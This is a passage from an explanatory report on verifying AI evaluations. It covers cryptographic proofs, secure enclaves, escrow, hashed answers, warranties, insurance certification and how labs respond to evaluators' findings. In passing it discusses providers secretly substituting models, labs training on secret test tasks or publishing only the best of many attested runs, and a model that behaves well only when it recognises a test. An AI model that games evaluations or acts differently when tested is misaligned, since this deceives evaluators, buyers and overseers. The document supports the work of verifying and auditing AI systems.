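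FlashProve is already practical for a short test. If each of the 500 tasks used 1,024 tokens, the most FlashProve can handle in one request, one chip could prove all the answers in about 78 minutes. The firm would download 9.4 gigabytes of proofs and could check them in less than two and a half hours. But a coding agent that reads a whole project needs far more than 1,024 tokens, so FlashProve cannot yet prove the results that matter most to the software firm.

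Proving every answer would be too expensive, at 72 times the normal chip time, but buyers don't need every proof. FlashProve works after the model has answered, so a customer could demand proofs for a random sample of requests. If a provider had used a substitute model for 10% of answers, 50 random proofs would expose it with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, as long as the customer treated a missing proof as a failure. This probability doesn't depend on how similar the substitute is, so the check would catch the previous release of Qwen that *API-TAIL* missed. Spot checks look like the best use of FlashProve for buyers, though a provider has to agree to them.

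Users also have to trust the software. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's main security guarantees, and one of FlashProve's two checking programs accepts only what those proofs cover. That program is slow, so users would normally run the faster one, which gave the same result on every test. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that its paper, formal proofs and working code all describe the same system. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

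### When both sides have secrets

Whoever produces a zero-knowledge proof needs both the model and the questions. The lab can keep its model from the evaluator, but the evaluator has to give the lab its tasks, and the lab might train on them. Bucknall and his co-authors call this kind of conflict a *mutual privacy problem*. In their definition, the model owner *M* and the evaluator *E* each have a set of private information, *P*, and a set of information that they require from the other, *R*. A mutual privacy problem exists when

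P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. For example, the evaluator needs to run the lab's secret model, and the lab needs the evaluator's secret tasks to run the model on them. A side may also need an assurance, such as evidence that the lab hasn't kept a copy of the tasks.

Evaluators usually lack that assurance. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 only on "semi-private" questions because they would have had to send the fully secret ones to OpenAI's computers. Many providers offer "zero data retention", a promise to delete what customers send. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that customers have no evidence that a provider's software keeps the promise. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests they had promised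 not to keep.

Evaluators can detect some leaks by planting fake secrets. HD Moore exposed leaks this way by putting fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watching for anyone who used them. An evaluator could hide a fake password in one of its 500 tasks. This would expose someone who stole the tasks and tried the password, but not a lab that secretly trained on them.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

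A *secure enclave* can protect both sides. It is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The test in the running example would go like this:

1. The lab and the evaluator read the test program, agree on it and calculate its fingerprint.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip measures what has loaded and signs a certificate with a key that its manufacturer built in.
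3. The lab checks the certificate against the agreed fingerprint and sends its model in encrypted form. The evaluator does the same with its tasks.
4. The program compares both files with the earlier commitments, runs and grades the 500 tasks, and releases only the two fingerprints and the result, "13 of 500", in a signed certificate.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes running the tests on a chip that hides the tasks from the lab and the model from the evaluator. The chip only has to run the model and sign the result, so this takes far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone who trusts the chip and the program it runs can check the result. A prototype built for the paper ran safety tests on Llama 3.1.

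Enclaves can also show the software firm whether it is using the model that was evaluated. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services in which a customer checks such a certificate before sending an encrypted prompt. Public logs keep the certificates so that auditors can later find out what ran on a given day. If the certificate for the firm's service contains the same model fingerprint as the evaluator's result, the firm is using the model that left 13 flaws. The certificate has to cover the weights as well as the program, because otherwise the provider could load another model. OpenAI said in November that it was testing a private service of this kind.

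The guarantee is weaker than a mathematical one. According to noze, it doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks on the H100, which might worry an evaluator if the enclave sits in the lab's own data centre. An enclave can also run a badly written program exactly as written. A certificate shows a customer which code is running, but someone still has to read that code. After Moore's investigation, the routing service OpenRouter cut off three providers, one of which was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. A single case can't show how common such failures are.

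### Escrow and hashed answers

*Escrow* is one of two simpler methods that need neither special chips nor elaborate proofs. The lab gives its model, and the evaluator its tasks, to a third party that runs the test and reports the score. Bucknall and colleagues note that training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars and that governments increasingly consider the theft of weights a security risk. Few labs would therefore hand their weights to a small nonprofit. A government body with secure computers would be a more realistic choice.

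With *hashed answers*, the evaluator publishes its questions with a hash of each answer instead of the answer itself. The lab runs its model, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches. Bricman proposed this in *Hashmarks* (2023) for subjects such as biological weapons, where the answers could be dangerous.

The method works only if the answers are hard to guess. Suppose the hash function is deliberately slow and takes one second per try. For a multiple-choice question with four options, anyone can find the answer within four seconds. If there are 100 million plausible answers, one computer would need about three years to try them all, but 1,000 computers would need little more than a day. Hashing also doesn't suit the 500 coding tasks, because a programmer can write secure code in many ways and the evaluator can't hash them all.

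| Method | Who sees the model | Who sees the tasks | Whom the parties must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The lab and the third party | The evaluator and the third party | The third party, for secrecy and an honest result |
| Secure enclave | The lab | The evaluator | The chip's manufacturer, the authors of the test program and whoever guards the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The lab | The evaluator and the lab | The lab, not to reuse the tasks, and the authors of the proof software |
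| Hashed answers | The lab | Everyone sees the questions, but only the evaluator has the answers | The lab, to report its score honestly, and the evaluator, to have hashed the right answers |

For the running example, the enclave is the best choice because it keeps both the model and the test tasks secret and can handle long tasks. An evaluator who didn't trust the lab with physical control of the machine could ask a third party to house it. The third party would guard a sealed machine instead of holding the model and the tasks itself.

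### Valid proof of an uninformative test

Proof of identity is worth more when the test is good. Consider again the strict evaluator, who passes 10% of bad systems, and the lenient one, who passes 60%. Both pass 95% of good ones, and the firm starts 50% confident that the system is good. Suppose it also thinks there is a 20% chance that the provider serves some other system, about which the report is no guide. After a pass, its confidence would be:

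| Evaluator | Without proof of identity | With proof of identity |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 59% | 61% |
| Strict | 82% | 90% |

Proof adds eight points to the strict evaluator's report but only two to the lenient one's. A lab could truthfully advertise "cryptographically proven" results from a test that most bad systems would pass, but the claim would be nearly useless to buyers.

A valid proof also would not show that the lab ran the test only once. A lab could run 20 attested tests in private and publish the certificate for the one it passed. The certificate would be genuine, but the buyer should treat it as the best of 20 results unless a registry had stored the commitments before the first run.

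The system around the model may differ from the one tested, even if the model is the same. Suppose the model in the running example could only write code during the test, but the firm uses it as an agent that can also run commands and read the company's passwords. The fingerprint of the weights still matches, but the agent can do harm that wasn't possible in the test. FlashProve's commitment covers only the weights. An enclave's certificate can also cover the provider's filters and standing instructions, since these are software, but it can't cover tools that the firm adds on its own computers. The firm would have to give the evaluator a copy of its set-up to test, or start with the permissions the model had in the original test and add others only after trying them on work where a mistake would do little damage.

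## Penalties, warranties and follow-up

A technical proof can show which model produced an answer, but nobody can prove in advance that a system will rarely fail. A lab can make its claim that a system will rarely fail more believable by agreeing to pay if the claim turns out to be false. This works only if the promise would cost a lab with a bad system more than it would cost a lab with a good one.

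Michael Spence set out the condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which explains why employers might pay more for educated workers even if education taught them nothing useful. In Spence's example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker only a half. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units. The less able worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so it isn't worthwhile. The able worker spends 0.75 to earn 1 more and comes out ahead. For a seller's claim, the condition is

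cost of the claim if true < gain from being believed < cost of the claim if false

Expense alone doesn't make a claim credible. A long, well-designed safety report costs a careless lab about as much as it costs a careful one, so buyers learn little from the money spent on it.

### A worked warranty

Suppose two sellers offer coding systems that look identical. Over a year, one system has a 1% chance of a serious failure and the other a 20% chance, and a failure costs the buyer $50,000. The expected loss is $500 with the good system and $10,000 with the bad one, so a buyer who could tell them apart would pay $9,500 more for the good one.

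A seller now offers a warranty that pays a fixed sum after a failure. If buyers take the offer as proof that the system is the good one, they will pay the extra $9,500 plus the warranty's value to them, which is 1% of the payout.

| Payout after a failure | Extra price buyers pay | Good seller's expected cost and gain | Bad seller's expected cost and gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $9,600 | Pays $100, gains $9,500 | Pays $2,000, gains $7,600 |
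| $50,000 | $10,000 | Pays $500, gains $9,500 | Pays $10,000, gains nothing |
| $100,000 | $10,500 | Pays $1,000, gains $9,500 | Pays $20,000, loses $9,500 |

The bad seller would copy the $10,000 warranty, so buyers should ignore it. Any payout above $50,000, the buyer's full loss, is too expensive for the bad seller to copy. But a very large payout, such as twice the loss, leaves the buyer with little reason to prevent the failure.

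A warranty shows what a seller believes about its system, and the seller may be wrong. Anthropic, for example, could have sincerely offered a warranty on its classifiers before it noticed the eleven-month gap in them. But a warranty at least compensates the buyer for the seller's mistake, which a favourable report alone does not.

### Why AI harms are hard to cover

Sellers and buyers often disagree about what caused an AI failure. The seller can blame the buyer's instructions or the tools the buyer connected. If buyers win only 40% of their claims under the $100,000 warranty, the bad seller's expected cost falls from $20,000 to $8,000. Buyers still pay about $9,900 extra, so the bad seller can profit by copying the warranty. The payout would have to exceed $125,000 to prevent this.

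Some losses are also larger than a lab could pay. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and its yearly chance is 0.1% at a careful lab and 2% at a careless one. A promise to cover the full loss would cost the careful lab an average of $10 million a year and the careless one $200 million. If being believed brings in $50 million a year, only the careful lab should make the promise. But a careless lab with assets of $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is only $20 million a year and it can profitably make the same promise. It also has a 90% chance of getting through five years without a disaster, by which time the executives who made the promise may have left.

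Finally, the victim may have no warranty. Hugging Face, for example, would have gained nothing from a promise that OpenAI had made to its own customers.

A lab can avoid some of these difficulties by guaranteeing a test result instead of the absence of harm. It might promise the software firm a $50,000 refund if an independent test of 500 new coding tasks finds more than 15 serious flaws. A system with a true flaw rate of 1% would trigger the refund less than once in 10,000 tests, and one with a rate of 5% about 98% of the time. Neither side has to wait for an accident or argue about its cause. But the guarantee covers only what the test measures, so it can't reassure a buyer about a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

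### What a false claim costs today

Ordinary contracts impose a fairly small cost on sellers. Software sellers commonly disclaim most warranties and cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the software firm pays $60,000 a year and a fault costs it $1 million, such a cap leaves it with at least $940,000 of the loss. The firm has no contract with an evaluator whose report it read online, so it would struggle to recover anything for a careless test. Companies often settle contract disputes privately, so other buyers don't learn whether anyone paid.

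Legal fines for false statements can cost a lab more, depending on their size. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. If one false reassurance brings a lab $50 million in sales, that fine wouldn't deter it even if punishment were certain. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a lab with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, so a chance above about 8% of paying it would outweigh the $50 million in sales. The AI Office has had the power to fine labs only since August 2026.

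American securities law has a longer record of enforcement. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had made false claims about their use of AI. They paid $400,000 in total. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) urged the SEC to keep bringing such cases, arguing that disclosure about cryptocurrency and cybersecurity had improved after prosecutions. The paper also noted that its proposed disclosure duties would not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic while both remained private.

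Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over material misstatements in such a filing, so Anthropic has more to lose from a false statement there than in a voluntary report. Buyers therefore have some reason to give extra weight to Anthropic's warning in the filing that it might soon meet its threshold for accelerated research.

People harmed by an AI system may be able to sue, and so can governments. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state alleges was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is about conduct rather than false claims, but it could make poor safeguards more expensive for a lab regardless of what the lab said about them.

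Claims that no law covers can still harm the reputation of those who make them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which publicly grades AI companies on safety, moved xAI down from fourth place to seventh and Meta up from sixth to fourth. OpenAI led in risk assessment partly because it worked with various outside testers, so labs can gain by inviting scrutiny. But a bad grade hurts a lab only if customers, staff or investors act on it. Rune Kvist, who runs an AI insurance start-up, told Fortune (2025) that companies were already walking back their voluntary safety commitments. An evaluator may have more to lose than a lab, since its business depends mostly on its credibility.

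### Insurance that depends on testing

Insurance can turn a rare loss into a regular cost. Suppose a policy pays $10 million, and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a claim at 0.5% for a good AI agent and 5% for a poor one. A fair yearly premium is $50,000 for the good agent and $500,000 for the poor one. The seller of the poor agent pays $450,000 more every year, even if nothing goes wrong.

This requires an insurer that can tell safe agents from dangerous ones and sets its premiums accordingly, which many insurers don't yet try to do. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes "silent" cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes AI and the insurer may have to pay for losses it never priced. Under such a policy, a company pays no more for using a dangerous agent than for using a safe one.

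Kvist's start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Reinsurance News reports that audit results determine both the cost and the availability of AIUC's insurance. Kvist compares this to cheaper car insurance for drivers whose cars have airbags. A seller whose agent does badly in the audit can therefore pay a higher premium or be unable to get cover.

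AIUC described its current certification process in July 2026 in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. AIUC says that outside auditors accredited under the standard check the agent's controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests, reviews the audit and issues the certificate. The agent is reassessed every year. One mandatory control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires outside experts to test text and voice agents for invented answers at least every three months. Sensiba, an audit firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, says that before certification, sellers fix the weaknesses found in testing.

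The certificate applies to an identified agent, including its tools and permissions. This suits buyers better than a certificate for the underlying model because, according to AIUC, testing the model alone can't establish whether the complete system is under control. AIUC also says that no certification or other assurance guarantees safety, and acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in demand for such checks.

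AIUC has an unusually broad commercial interest in certification. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser notes that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Sellers choose their own auditors, as bond issuers choose rating agencies. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any bad agent they certified. But AIUC's launch announcement described the policies as backed by other insurers, so the strength of this reply depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself pays. Suppose certifying a bad agent earns AIUC $100,000 and adds $1 million to expected claims. If AIUC pays 20% of the claims, its share is $200,000 and it loses $100,000 overall. At 5%, its share is only $50,000, and it makes a $50,000 profit.

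Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get a policy backed by an AIUC-1 certificate, after a process that included more than 5,000 simulated attacks. This kind of publicity is about policies sold, but a buyer would learn more about how strict AIUC is from the claims it pays and the certificates it refuses.

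The amounts are also small compared with the worst risks. At its launch, AIUC said its policies covered losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Armilla AI, a competitor, offers up to $25 million, including for other people's financial losses when a model makes errors or measurably underperforms. Even $50 million is only 5% of SB 53's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage, so insurance of this size suits the risks the software firm faces much better than the ones a regulator worries about.

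### What labs do about bad findings

Even without a fine or an insurance claim, an unfavourable evaluation could have consequences for a lab if the lab had to fix the problems the evaluator found. The best evidence on whether labs fix them is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center. For the paper, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, then looked for public responses to the reports' findings.

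| Stage | Number | Rule for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Distinct findings about leading models, in 449 reports published from March 2023 to August 2026 |
| Trackable findings | 211 | Adverse, based on evidence from tests, about an identifiable model or developer, and possibly a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks |
| Significant risks | 179 | Also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance |
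| No adequate public response | 154 | The company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response |

The 154 findings without an adequate response make up 86.0% of the 179, and the other 25 had one. An adequate response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly "with explicit attribution", which presumably means linking it to the evaluator's finding. For example, a lab would qualify if it wrote that it had retrained its filter after the evaluator showed that the filter missed coded requests. Thanking the evaluator and promising to keep improving would not be enough, and neither would fixing the filter without telling anyone.

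The 86.0% covers only findings that were safety hazards under a lab's own framework, not all 1,120. Many of the others needed no response because, for example, they were favourable or concerned no particular company. The figure also leaves out ordinary quality problems like those that worry the software firm, unless a lab's framework counted them as safety hazards. Using the labs' own frameworks was sensible, since a lab can't easily dismiss a hazard that its own policy recognises.

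Deciding what is "proportionate" takes judgement, but moderate mistakes wouldn't change the overall result. If the researchers had wrongly classed 20 adequate responses as inadequate, 75% of findings would still lack an adequate response. Timing is a better reason for caution, because labs had less than four months to respond publicly to a finding from August 2026, and some may still do so.

Governments did little more. Casper and colleagues found documented evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 trackable findings, or 19%, and only one of these led to binding action. A lab that ignored an evaluator therefore seldom had to fear that a government would force it to act.

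### Fixed or ignored

Labs may have fixed many of the 154 faults without saying so. Disclosing a weakness could help attackers or give a lawyer useful evidence, and a lab may just include the fix in its next model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that companies largely control what becomes public about evaluations. The 86.0% therefore reflects only public responses, and the share of faults that labs neglected could be much lower.

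But this objection doesn't help a buyer who has to decide about a particular fault. Suppose labs publicly respond to 14 of every 100 serious findings, as in the study, and fix an unknown number of the others quietly:

| Faults fixed in total | Fixed publicly | Fixed quietly | Not fixed | Chance that a fault with no public response is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 0 | 86 | 0% |
| 50 | 14 | 36 | 50 | 42% |
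| 90 | 14 | 76 | 10 | 88% |

The public record is the same in every row, so a buyer can't tell from it which row is true and has to guess. Suppose an unfixed fault would cost the software firm $50,000 on average, and extra human review that prevents the loss costs $15,000. If the chance of a quiet fix is 42%, the firm's expected loss without review is about $29,000, so it should pay for the review. If the chance is 88%, the expected loss is about $6,000, which is less than the review costs.

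Careful labs gain no extra sales from fixes they don't publicize. To get credit for a fix, a lab could invite the evaluator to test it. This meets Spence's condition for a credible signal, because a retest is less risky for a lab that fixed the fault than for one that ignored it and could get a second bad report.

### A reply, a deadline and a retest

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Brundage and colleagues likewise observe that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. American practice in the industries that the study names suggests what each part of a follow-up system could look like:

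| Part | Existing practice | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The FDA's warning letters to food and drug companies usually ask for a written answer within 15 working days | The lab says within 15 working days whether it has fixed the fault, will fix it by a stated date, disputes it or accepts the risk, and gives its reasons |
| Deadline | Certain criticisms of an accounting firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes them within 12 months | The lab has 30 days to fix a serious fault before the evaluator may publish the details, and limits risky uses in the meantime |
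| Retest | The nuclear regulator inspects a plant further after a serious finding | The evaluator tests the changed version on new tasks |
| Public status | The National Transportation Safety Board publicly records whether responses to its recommendations are acceptable | A registry shows each finding as open, fix claimed, fix confirmed, disputed, risk accepted or overdue |

The time limits for AI are only suggestions. They are much shorter than the 12 months in accounting because labs replace their models so often. The status of each fault should be public from the start, even if dangerous details are not. A buyer can use the entry "serious cybersecurity fault, overdue" without learning how to exploit the fault. Flaw reports from people outside the formal evaluation could go through the same steps.

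"Fix claimed" and "fix confirmed" need to be separate entries, because only the second depends on someone other than the lab. For example, the lab whose coding system left flaws in 12.5% of login tasks says it has cut the rate to 1%. The evaluator gives the new version 50 new login tasks and confirms the fix if it finds no more than one flaw. A system with a true rate of 1% would pass about 91% of the time, and an unrepaired one about 1% of the time. If the software firm had thought a fix was 42% likely, a pass would raise that to 98%. The tasks have to be new so that the lab can't have trained the model on them.

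Rare faults take many more runs to retest. If a fault appeared once in 10,000 tasks, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without the fault to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Inspecting the repair itself may be better. To confirm that a lab had repaired the monitoring of its own agents, evaluators would need the kind of inside access that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends.

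A confirmed fix can also stop working. AIUC lists changes to an AI system that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model version, different instructions, additional tools or wider permissions. The registry could reopen a finding after any change that affects the fix, or after an incident that resembles the original fault. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports a proposal by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national database of AI incidents, which would make repeat incidents easier to notice.

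Labs could object that evaluators make mistakes, and that answering every minor complaint would take staff away from serious problems. The rules should therefore apply only above a stated level of risk, as the Belfer Center's second selection did. A lab that disputes a finding could ask for a retest by a different evaluator, and the registry would show both results. An evaluator whose findings repeatedly failed retests would lose credibility.

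Labs might also invite fewer evaluators if each finding created more work, so the same duty should apply to findings by uninvited outsiders. Where outsiders can't access a system, the law would also have to require the lab to allow testing.

Someone also has to penalise labs financially for not responding to findings. A regulator could fine a lab for an overdue reply, and an insurer could raise its premium, but customers can act without waiting for either. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* already tells auditors to check that an organisation tracks findings, closes them and documents the corrections. The software firm could extend this to its supplier with a contract clause that halves the firm's $5,000 monthly fee while any serious finding is overdue. If 1,000 customers had the same clause and fee, the lab would lose $2.5 million a month. To end the loss, the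 lab would have to fix the fault, if it hadn't already, and pass a short retest.
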